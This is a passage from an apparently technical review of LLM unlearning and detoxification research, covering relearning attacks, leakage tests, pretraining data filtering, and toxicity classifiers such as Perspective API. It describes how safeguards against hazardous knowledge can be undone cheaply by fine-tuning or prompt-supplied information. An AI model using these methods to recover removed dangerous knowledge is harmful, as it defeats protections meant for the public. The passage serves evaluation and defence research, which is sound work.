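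How thorough unlearning must be depends on who might try to recover the knowledge. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish between suppressing a behaviour, weakening the model's internal representations, and true forgetting, where the model is equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. They consider suppression enough against someone who can only query a model for copied text, but argue that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting. None of the methods they reviewed reliably achieves it. Their survey concentrates on changes to already trained models, so this conclusion does not apply to partial retraining with SISA.

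### Traces that ordinary tests miss

The easiest way to find suppressed knowledge is to ask about it differently. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) uses three kinds of question about real facts. For one fact, the direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the space shuttle Challenger broke apart. The reverse question gives the answer, 73 seconds, and asks for the shuttle. The indirect question identifies the disaster only by its date. A fact counts as forgotten only if none of the questions reveals it. Training includes no indirect questions, so these test whether forgetting extends to an unseen form of question.

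Asking the same question repeatedly can also recover knowledge that seemed forgotten. Most benchmarks make the model choose its most probable token at every step, whereas products usually sample from the probabilities. *Leak@k* reports that, on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, information that seems forgotten when the model always chooses the most probable token reappears under ordinary sampling. If each answer independently leaks with probability $p$, the chance of at least one leak in $k$ answers is $1-(1-p)^k$. A 2% chance per answer becomes 64% over 50 answers, so a company with many users can't rely on seeing one answer without a leak.

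*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained decoders to recover text from the hidden states of unlearned models. On the TOFU benchmark, the hidden states leaked more than the outputs did after nearly every unlearning method tested. On a test of word-for-word recall, the outputs contained almost none of the text, but the decoders recovered a significant amount from several layers.

Such decoders can overstate or understate what a model knows. A decoder is itself a trained model and may supply part of the answer, so its results are most informative when it finds less in a model that never learned the text. A decoder that finds nothing doesn't prove removal, because the weights can hold a fact that a particular prompt doesn't bring into the hidden states. Deeb and Roger point out that simple probes find little in models treated with RMU, the method that redirects hidden states, although attackers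 have recovered knowledge from such models by questioning them.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Further training is a stronger test, but its results are easy to misread. If a tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on the woman's address and the model then gives it, the tester may have taught the model the address again. Counting the training steps helps only if the tester also knows how many a model that never learned the address would need.

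Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by splitting the facts to be forgotten into two groups. They unlearn both, retrain the model on the first, and measure its accuracy on the second. Suppose a company has made its model forget 1,000 unrelated addresses. A tester would retrain it on 800 of them and then ask for the other 200. The 800 addresses don't reveal the other 200, so if the model can now give them, they were still in its weights.

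The test also needs a control model that never learned either group, because retraining can raise scores in other ways, perhaps by teaching the model the question format or making some answers look more plausible. Deeb and Roger checked this with randomly generated names and birth years. After retraining on one group, a model that had never learned any of them answered at most 31.2% of the questions about the other group correctly, compared with 25% from guessing. They could not run this check on real facts because the model's initial training had already included them, so for those they relied on choosing facts with little overlap.

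Their main experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and three sets of real facts: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions from MMLU, and hazardous-knowledge questions from WMDP with overlapping items removed. They unlearned plain statements of the facts and then used multiple-choice questions, 628 for retraining and 157 for testing. They compared gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, at settings that cost no more than 5% of the model's accuracy on material it should keep. Their measure was

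$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}},$$

with both accuracies measured on the second group of facts. For knowledge from the model's first training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the event dates.

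The 88% figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because random guessing scores 25%. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%. That is 27.8 points above guessing, compared with 35 for the original model, or about 79% as much. Even so, most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

The results differed for the invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%, close to guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to undo. Models also learn about TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning, so that benchmark may make unlearning look more durable than it would be for a real person's data, but the evidence for this comes from a single fine-tuned dataset.

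A high score on this test shows that knowledge remained, but a low score does not prove that it was removed. To check whether the test could find well-hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays dropped from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%. The test therefore detected facts that were certainly still present. It might fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model. It also can't measure the removal of a skill like programming, which does not divide into independent facts.

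### High forget quality beside high leakage

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that passed the usual test of forgetting still revealed the unlearned information when questioned in varied ways. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all of TOFU's invented authors, then applied six unlearning methods. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) presents the results to a wider audience.

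Two of the methods, SPUL and ICUL, change the prompt instead of the model's weights. SPUL adds a few learned vectors, and ICUL adds examples that include a wrong answer. Their forget quality, a score that compares the model with one never trained on the authors to be forgotten, was already modest for two authors and close to zero for 20 (0.001 for SPUL and 0.006 for ICUL).

The other four methods (NPO, its variant SimNPO, RMU and AltPO) change the weights. AltPO also trains the model to give plausible alternative answers. Gupta and colleagues tested all four for leakage on the smallest task, which has two authors and 40 questions. A second language model varied each question in eight ways, and a judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

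| Method | Forget quality | Replies that leaked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5 |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 |

SimNPO reduced leakage by only about 13 points despite a seemingly near-perfect forget quality of 0.999. Forget quality is measured only on prepared answers to plainly worded questions, so it is weak evidence of whether a model will withhold the unlearned information when asked other questions.

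It is harder to say how much knowledge remained, because the leakage test was not also run on a model that had never been taught the facts. Gupta and colleagues used such a model as the reference for forget quality but report no leakage rate for it. That rate could be well above zero, since some answers are easy to guess. Their main example is the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, whose name suggests the answer, Kuwait City.

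The judge model also made mistakes. In a check of ten replies, a human reviewer disagreed with it on three. One reply said the author's parents were an architect and a journalist. They were a florist and a game developer, but the judge gave the reply 0.739. Gupta and colleagues report a strong correlation (0.924) between the judge's scores and the word overlap between the reply and the right answer. This is weak evidence that the judge is reliable, because the wrong reply about the parents also shares most of its words with the right one.

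Other leaks are hard to explain as guesses. After AltPO, for example, the model named the author's literary prize in the exact words of the reference answer. The unlearning clearly left some knowledge in place, but the leakage rates probably overstate how much.

Plain translations of the questions into seven languages produced a leak rate of only 2.95%. Gupta and colleagues warn against comparing this rate directly with the others because they measured it by word overlap. No replies in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese counted as leaks. If the reference answers were in English, word overlap could have missed correct replies in another script.

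### Unlearning aimed at weak directions

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why forgotten knowledge returns so easily. They computed the principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations on texts to be forgotten. These components are the directions along which the activations vary, ranked by strength, and the first few accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning by gradient ascent mainly changed the activations along these strong directions. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, while changes along the weak directions lasted better.

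Their simplified analysis gives the share of the change along direction $k$ that $t$ steps of relearning reverse:

$$\text{share reversed}\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,t}.$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the direction and $c$ is a positive constant. If $c\,\sigma_k^2\,t=3$ for a strong direction, relearning reverses 95% of the change. Over the same number of steps, it reverses only 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

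Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the mean and the strongest components from the hidden states before calculating the unlearning loss, so the loss acts mainly on the weak directions. Ren, Song and colleagues attribute the collapse of heavily edited models to changes in weak directions, so MCU could plausibly harm other abilities.

Xiao and colleagues used the split test from 2024. The table shows percent accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. MLP Breaking is an unlearning loss that pushes the outputs of MLP layers to be orthogonal to their original values. CIR, an earlier technique, removes the strong components from the training gradient instead of the loss.

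| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 64.1 |
| RMU with both | 31.7 | 43.3 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
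| MLP Breaking with both | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

MCU alone lowered accuracy after retraining by only 0.7 points with RMU and 3.8 with MLP Breaking, and it reduced general knowledge in both cases. It helped more when combined with CIR. The best combination kept accuracy after retraining within seven points of guessing, with almost no loss of general knowledge. It beat plain MLP Breaking by 24.2 points, 18.6 of which came from CIR.

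The extra computation is modest, mainly to find the components once before unlearning starts. It is uncertain whether the protection would survive a more persistent attacker. By the formula above, relearning would eventually reverse the weak directions too, although Xiao and colleagues argue separately that the training signal along them averages out. An earlier method, RepNoise, was also claimed to resist fine-tuning, but Deeb and Roger tried a wide range of training settings on a model supplied by RepNoise's developers and recovered as much accuracy as by fine-tuning the original model.

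### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Another approach discards the weights that may still hold the knowledge. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. A student that starts from random weights receives only the teacher's outputs, so it can't inherit knowledge that those outputs don't show.

To test whether imitation alone removes knowledge, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) took a model with unwanted knowledge and fine-tuned it to imitate one that had never encountered that knowledge. Even with this ideal target, which real unlearning methods can only approximate, a few steps of further fine-tuning brought the knowledge back. By contrast, a student with random starting weights learned the wanted behaviour from an unlearned teacher without the unwanted abilities. A model can therefore learn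 to imitate the right outputs and still keep the knowledge in its old weights.

Training a student from random weights takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also propose a compromise called UNDO. It adds noise to a copy of the unlearned model's weights and then trains this copy to match the unlearned model. More noise makes the unlearning more robust but requires more training to restore the model's other abilities.

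On small artificial language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO at its strongest setting was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% as much computation and needed labels for only 0.01% of the original training data. UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

For a large model, 60–80% of the compute needed for full retraining is far too much to use on a single erasure request. It is easier to justify when a company already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one and can unlearn the material first. But if the unlearned teacher still gives the address in some of its answers, a student trained on those answers could learn it again.

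### Keeping the knowledge out during pretraining

Developers can avoid having to remove knowledge by keeping the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biological knowledge that could serve as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data.

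Their filter has two stages. A search looks for blocklisted terms, and about 92% of the pretraining documents pass without further checks. A small classifier then examines the rest and removes those it classifies as being about the target subject. In a stricter version, the developers skip the classifier and remove every document that the search flags, including harmless biology. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

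The filtered models scored low on the target knowledge and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could resist. But the models were weak by current standards, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training the unfiltered model when it reached 50% on the biology part of WMDP.

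#### Active suppression during training

Filtering misses some relevant text, which a model can still learn from. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) therefore combined filtering with unlearning during pretraining. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They ranked the documents by medical content with a classifier and removed the top-ranked ones, which held 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining data, they took one gradient ascent step on the most medical of the removed documents.

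Gradient ascent ruins finished models, but Glarou and Jaggi suggest that it works here because ordinary training continued between the ascent steps and kept supporting the model's other abilities. They also tried six more complex losses on their smallest model, and none gave a better balance between resistance and general performance.

They measured resistance by fine-tuning each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. The table gives the number of tokens this took, in millions. Token filtering removes medical terms from inside documents, and the RMU column shows a filtered model that received RMU after training.

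| Model size (million weights) | Filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.05 times |
| 224 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.07 times |
| 521 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.53 times |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.36 times |

A filtered model is close to one that never learned the subject, and DETER makes the subject harder to learn than it would be for such a model, so it does more than remove knowledge. It also slightly worsened performance on neighbouring subjects. In the largest model, DETER raised the loss on biology questions by 0.59 relative to an unfiltered model, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone. The loss on medical questions rose by 4.09.

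One side experiment shows why testers should try to reverse unlearning before judging whether knowledge has been removed. Training software keeps running averages of past gradients. When the ordinary steps and the ascent steps shared these averages, the smallest model finished training with a medical loss 10.99 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.47 when the averages were separate. Nearly all of this extra loss disappeared in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and full recovery took about the same number of tokens either way.

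The 20-fold advantage is large, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining tokens. Fine-tuning undid every method within the budget tested. In a longer attack, the model trained with DETER stayed behind the filtered model on medical questions but ended level with the model trained with token filtering. Glarou and Jaggi did not test hazardous knowledge or models larger than about 1 billion weights.

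These token counts can't be compared with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi stopped once a model predicted medical papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data, and part of that improvement may come from the model adapting to the papers' style. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions about the target subject.

#### Knowledge in removable weights

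*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes selective gradient masking, which lets the model learn the unwanted subject but steers that learning into a designated set of weights. The developer can then delete those weights before releasing the model, and could keep the complete version for trusted users.

The method also tolerates labelling errors. When a filter misses a document, the model learns from it as usual. With gradient masking, little of the information in missed documents ended up in the weights the developer keeps. In tests with an artificial two-language dataset and with biology articles from Wikipedia, masking balanced forgetting and retained ability better than filtering did. It also resisted adversarial fine-tuning, unlike ordinary unlearning after training, but it made training less efficient.

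#### The cost of undoing a filter

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues measured how hard it is to reverse a data filter in models trained on protein sequences instead of words, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026). They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. Performance hardly changed on other proteins but got worse on viral ones, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the score for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it.

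Fine-tuning on the removed protein families restored the lost performance, and for the largest model this cost at most about 80 dollars in computing time. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than 100 dollars. Filtering may therefore be far more durable than unlearning after training but still affordable to undo. For dangerous subjects, finding the right data and having the skill to use it may be greater obstacles than the price.

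The protein results give some reason to expect better protection in larger models. Recovery took less than 0.04 exaFLOPs ($10^{18}$ calculations) for the model with 35 million weights and at least 14 for the one with 3 billion, so the computation required rose at least 350-fold while model size rose about 86-fold. The filtered models in *DETER* do not show this extra benefit. Recovery took slightly fewer tokens as the models grew, so the computation required rose no faster than their size.

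#### What prevention cannot do

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Adding circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's hidden states on harmful text, gave some protection. None of their defences withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

Filtering and the other pretraining methods also require developers to decide before training what the model should not learn. They can do this for a subject like biological weapons, but the woman who wants her address forgotten will usually make her request after the company has trained the model. If the company has published the weights, it can release a corrected version, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

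## What toxicity means and how it is measured

Most researchers who test detoxification rely on a toxicity classifier, which predicts how readers would react to a text. They do this because they have no known answer for whether a text is abusive, as they would for an edited fact or an address the model was meant to forget. The success they report therefore depends on the classifier as well as the model.

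### A definition based on readers' reactions

The most widely used classifier is Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched in 2017. A program sends it a text and receives a score between 0 and 1. As Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) recount in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition concerns tone and its effect on readers, which separates toxicity from four things that people often confuse with it:

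- **Hatred** targets people for a characteristic such as race or religion. An insult to a referee can be toxic without being hateful.
- **Bias** may appear only across many texts. A model that makes every engineer in its stories a man need not write a single toxic sentence.
- **Danger** depends on what a reader can do with the text, however polite it is.
- **Profanity** is a matter of vocabulary. A friend can swear with delight and drive nobody away.

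The definition has weaknesses. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, so toxic text can also hold readers' attention. They also point out that the people who labelled Jigsaw's training comments could mark one as toxic for either its rudeness or its likely effect, whereas the published definition requires both.

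Jigsaw adjusted the scores to express the probability that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. It did this on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, so a score of 0.7 there means odds of 7 to 3. If only 5% of texts are toxic, the odds for the same score are 19 times lower and the probability falls to about 11%, assuming the classifier otherwise works equally well on both sets of texts.

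### Four difficult texts

A history lesson might quote a slur to show how newspapers once wrote about a minority. The lesson is not rude to its readers, so it is probably not toxic by the definition, but a classifier that reacts to particular words may give it a high score. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) lists quoted abuse among the texts that human raters found ambiguous, along with satire and rudeness towards hateful groups.

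A reclaimed word is a former slur that members of a group now use among themselves. Whether it offends depends on who says it to whom. Perspective receives only the text, so it gives the same words the same score whether they are a greeting between friends or an insult from a stranger. Hartmann and colleagues report that it flags reclaimed slurs disproportionately often. Welbl and colleagues consider it unsafe for a language model to generate reclaimed words because a model belongs to no group, though they accept that some applications need a different rule.

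The sentence "They are lovely people, but nobody should expect them to run a bank" contains no rude word, but the definition covers it because it is disrespectful and could well drive its targets out of a discussion. Classifiers often miss such sentences because recognising the insult requires background knowledge.

Calm, accurate instructions for sabotaging a car's brakes are not toxic by this definition. A model could get a perfect score on a toxicity test and still help with an attack, so developers test for hazardous knowledge separately, with benchmarks such as WMDP.

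### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) created the standard toxicity test for language models, *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first halves, which averaged about 12 tokens, became the prompts. About 22,000 of the prompts were themselves toxic, scoring at least 0.5.

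For each prompt, the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, sampled at random from its more probable next tokens. Perspective scores each continuation. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of continuation $j$ for prompt $i$, and there are $N$ prompts, the two main measures are

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j\le 25}s_{ij},$$

$$\text{toxicity probability}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\max_{j\le 25}s_{ij}\ge 0.5\Big],$$

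where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Expected maximum toxicity shows how high the worst score typically is. Toxicity probability shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations counts as toxic.

Both measures can look bad for a model whose average score is low. Suppose two models each continue the same prompt 25 times:

| Model | Scores | Average | Maximum | Any toxic continuation? |
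|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 continuations at 0.02, one at 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.95 | Yes |
| B | All 25 continuations at 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | No |

Model A has the lower average but the much higher maximum, which matters more to a company with many users.

The number of continuations sampled affects the result, as the number of repeated questions does after unlearning. If each continuation independently has a 2.6% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic text is 48% over 25 continuations but only 12% over five. HELM, a large public comparison of language models, used five, so its figures can't be compared with the original ones. Gehman and colleagues sampled only ten continuations for PPLM, a slow detoxification method, which by itself would make PPLM look better than the methods with 25.

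Research in 2020 found that language models often produced toxic text even after harmless prompts. Across five models, toxicity probability was between 44% and 60% for non-toxic prompts and between 82% and 90% for toxic ones. GPT-3's figures were 50% and 87%. These early models lacked the preference training that developers now use, so the figures are a historical baseline and do not describe current assistants.

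Gehman and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with their own judgments. The correlation was 0.83 for 100 web documents but 0.65 for 100 texts written by GPT-2. Perspective was trained on people's comments, and it was less reliable on the machine-written text that the benchmark uses it to score.

### Automatic scores and human judgment

Welbl and colleagues examined how this weakness changes when developers push the scores very low. They trained models with 1.4 billion weights on web text and reduced toxicity in three ways: removing training documents with high Perspective scores, filtering the model's output with a separate classifier, and using PPLM. Their strictest data filter kept 22% of the documents. Combined with the output filter, it cut toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 44% to 1%.

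They then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations from each version of the model. The raters agreed that the methods reduced toxicity on average. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, raters found far fewer toxic texts than the scores implied. One text that scored 0.95 advertised double bass and bassoon lessons. The gap between scores and ratings widened as detoxification became stronger, and after the strongest interventions, most of the high-scoring texts were false alarms.

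As toxic text becomes rarer, a larger share of the texts a classifier flags are harmless, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 200 of 1,000 texts are toxic, it flags 180 of them and 16 harmless texts, so 8% of its flags are wrong. If detoxification leaves only 10 toxic texts, it flags 9 of them and about 20 harmless ones, so 69% of its flags are wrong. Reducing the number of flagged texts further would then mostly remove harmless text.

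The false alarms were more common for some subjects than others. Of the texts Perspective scored above 0.5, 4.1% from the original model contained the word "gay", compared with 30.2% from the model with the strictest data filter. One of the researchers read 50 flagged texts and judged about a third to be false alarms, a third unclear and a third toxic. This was a rough check by one person, but it suggests that a developer who kept lowering the score would partly teach the model to avoid mentioning gay people.

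### Worse models of minority language

Data filtering also made the models worse at predicting text by and about minority groups. Welbl and colleagues compared each filtered model's loss with the original model's loss on the same texts. Loss increased more for Wikipedia sentences about female actors than for those about male actors, although the original model's losses on the two were almost equal (3.414 and 3.412). Among ethnic groups, loss increased most for text about Hispanic Americans. It also increased more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English, and the original model was already worse at predicting the African-American English tweets.

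Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern with methods applied after training. They detoxified GPT-2 in four ways, using a large set of labelled news comments, and tested it on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, versions of the same tweets in African-American English, and harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The two dialect sets had matching content, so a difference between them was unlikely to come from the topic.

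They measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token, so a higher value means worse predictions. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minority identities. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. GeDi, a method whose strength can be varied, widened this gap steadily as its strength increased, to almost 400 times at an extreme setting.

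Xu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare continuations from the detoxified models with those from plain GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. Every method reduced toxicity, but the text usually became less fluent and less relevant, and this loss was greater for prompts in African-American English. The researchers acknowledge that part of the loss may come from training on news comments and testing on tweets.

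A small increase in loss does not prove that a method is fair. Suppose an output filter lets each text through with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. The filtered model then gives a text at least $\varepsilon$ times its original probability, and for a text of $n$ tokens

$$\text{increase in loss per token}\le\frac{-\ln\varepsilon}{n}.$$

A filter that accepted texts about women only once in 100 million attempts would raise the loss on a 100-token text by at most 0.18 per token. Welbl and colleagues therefore advise treating a large gap in loss between groups as evidence of bias, but not assuming that a small gap rules bias out.

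Both experiments used models that are small by today's standards, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to current assistants. The cause they identified is better established. Hartmann and colleagues cite repeated findings that Perspective flags African-American English and text about LGBTQ people too often while missing much of the hatred aimed at minorities. Classifiers are not necessarily too strict overall, despite the false alarms in high-scoring texts. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that Perspective and a similar classifier, Detoxify, rated toxicity lower than people did on its set of human-rated sentences.

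### Disagreement and dialect

Researchers usually check a classifier against human ratings, but raters often disagree. Their agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.49 in Welbl and colleagues' ratings of the original model, and 0.68 for the toxicity ratings in the 2026 comparison. Clearer instructions could settle some disagreements, such as those over quoted abuse. Others reflect real differences between readers, and instructions could settle these only by specifying whose reaction counts.

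Averaging the ratings hides differences between raters. If eight of ten raters see nothing wrong with a sentence and the two who belong to the group it describes find it insulting, the average is 0.2 and the sentence counts as harmless. Xu and colleagues removed comments from their training data if between 10% and 50% of raters had called them toxic. This makes the labels cleaner but leaves disputed cases out of the classifier's training.

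An alternative is to predict each group's reaction separately. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) asks people and language models to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 online comments toxic. It then compares these estimates with direct ratings from other people in those groups, so their accuracy can be measured even when the groups disagree.

According to Xu and colleagues, dialect bias enters toxicity labels in two ways. Raters who don't know African-American English may mistake ordinary expressions for abuse. Much real abuse is also directed at minorities, so words for those groups appear often in toxic comments, and a classifier can learn to treat the words as a sign of toxicity. In tests by Welbl and colleagues, Perspective scored 27.9% of tweets in African-American English above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 15.4% of those in White-aligned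 English.

The same bias can distort a test of a language model. With tweets as prompts, the original model's automatically scored toxicity probability was 72% for African-American English and 59% for White-aligned English. Human raters found almost no difference between the continuations, with average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10. With only 100 texts for each model and dialect, the raters could have missed a modest gap, but their ratings don't support the large gap in the automatic scores.

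### Changing versions and other languages

Perspective's scores also changed over time because Jigsaw retrained the classifier, often without announcing it. When Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentences for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), the number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%).

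Newer toxicity scores can't be compared with older ones, though they may well be more accurate. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the texts behind HELM's ranking of 37 models, the share of texts rated toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its texts were the same. A recent detoxification method's expected maximum toxicity also fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on unchanged text. A new method can therefore seem to beat an old one merely because its texts were scored later. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all texts at the same time and publishing them with the date of scoring.

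Scores also vary between languages. Perspective supports 18, but Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that it rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. In another test they cite, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. The experiments by Gehman, Welbl, Xu and their colleagues all used English, so they cannot show whether a model that rarely produces toxic text in English also rarely does so in Hindi.

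### Measurement in 2025 and 2026

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. After that, nobody will be able to repeat an experiment that relied on it. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which provide a baseline for those texts but not for new ones.

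A deeper problem they found is that researchers used Perspective both to filter training data (29 of the papers they reviewed) and to evaluate language models (61 papers). If the same classifier is used for both, a model that has learned the classifier's mistakes gets a good score because of them.

Recent papers keep the 2020 measures but change the prompts or the classifier. *Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer Fusion with a Calibration Model* (Tian, Deng and colleagues, 2025) still uses RealToxicityPrompts, testing on 1,199 especially difficult prompts. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) samples 25 continuations and reports the same two measures, but it takes its prompts from ToxiGen, which includes subtle abuse of minorities, and scores the continuations with Detoxify. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses ToxiGen, along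 with a collection of implicit hate speech. ToxiGen and the implicit hate speech collection cover polite but demeaning sentences better than a test built around rude words, provided the classifier can recognise such sentences.

Switching from Perspective to Detoxify does not remove the old problems. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. According to its documentation, it treats profanity as toxic whatever the writer's intent. Shao and colleagues use Detoxify both to choose among rewritten training texts and to grade the models trained on them. Hartmann and colleagues criticise the same circularity in the use of Perspective.

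Many researchers now ask a language model to judge toxicity instead. They can give it a written definition and the surrounding conversation, and ask it to rate severity. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), which analyses posts about immigration to the United States, uses a language model to rate severity because Perspective estimates only how likely a text is to be toxic. The study uses Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights because GPT-4.1-nano, which matched human ratings better, cost almost ten times as much.

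*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* compares 240 combinations of judge model, prompt and rating scale on tests of toxicity and sentiment. In 67% of them, the ratings differed significantly from human ones. On toxicity, the judges' ratings were still closer to human ratings than those of older classifiers. Detoxify's ratings were too low by 1.03 points on average and Perspective's by 0.82. This comparison somewhat favours the judges if the human scale measures severity, which Perspective was never meant to estimate. Changing the judge design could also change which language model was rated less toxic, so a single judge's ranking may reflect its prompt and scale more than the models it ranks. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise a classifier with published weights and a fixed version, so that others can repeat the measurement.

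## How detoxification methods work

To make a language model produce less abuse, developers can change its training data, its choice of output words, its hidden states or its weights. Most tests of these methods report toxicity probability or expected maximum toxicity, but they use different prompts, classifiers and settings, so it makes sense to compare methods only within the same test.

### Filtering and rewriting the training data

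Before training, a developer can filter out documents that a toxicity classifier scores highly. With an existing model, the developer can continue training on clean text. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried this on GPT-2 Large with the least toxic 2% of a web corpus, about 150,000 documents, and toxicity probability fell from 52% to 36%. Gehman and colleagues had found that models trained further this way were less toxic when generating without a prompt, but that prompts could still elicit toxic text. They suggested that the models may have memorised toxic passages, or that toxic examples are especially hard to unlearn.

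Filtering also removes the examples from which a model learns to recognise abuse. Longpre and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on filtered data were worse at identifying toxic text and at answering questions in most subjects, according to *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

Rewriting is meant to keep the content of a document and change only its abusive wording. Shao and colleagues prompt a language model to rewrite each toxic text, while a smaller model trained on toxic text predicts the same next word. At every step, a program lowers the scores of the words that the toxic model favours most strongly compared with the rewriting model. The further apart the two models' predictions are, the more words it lowers and the more it lowers them. The program then produces several versions and picks the one with the highest value of

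$$\lambda\,(1-\text{toxicity})+(1-\lambda)\,\text{similarity to the original}.$$

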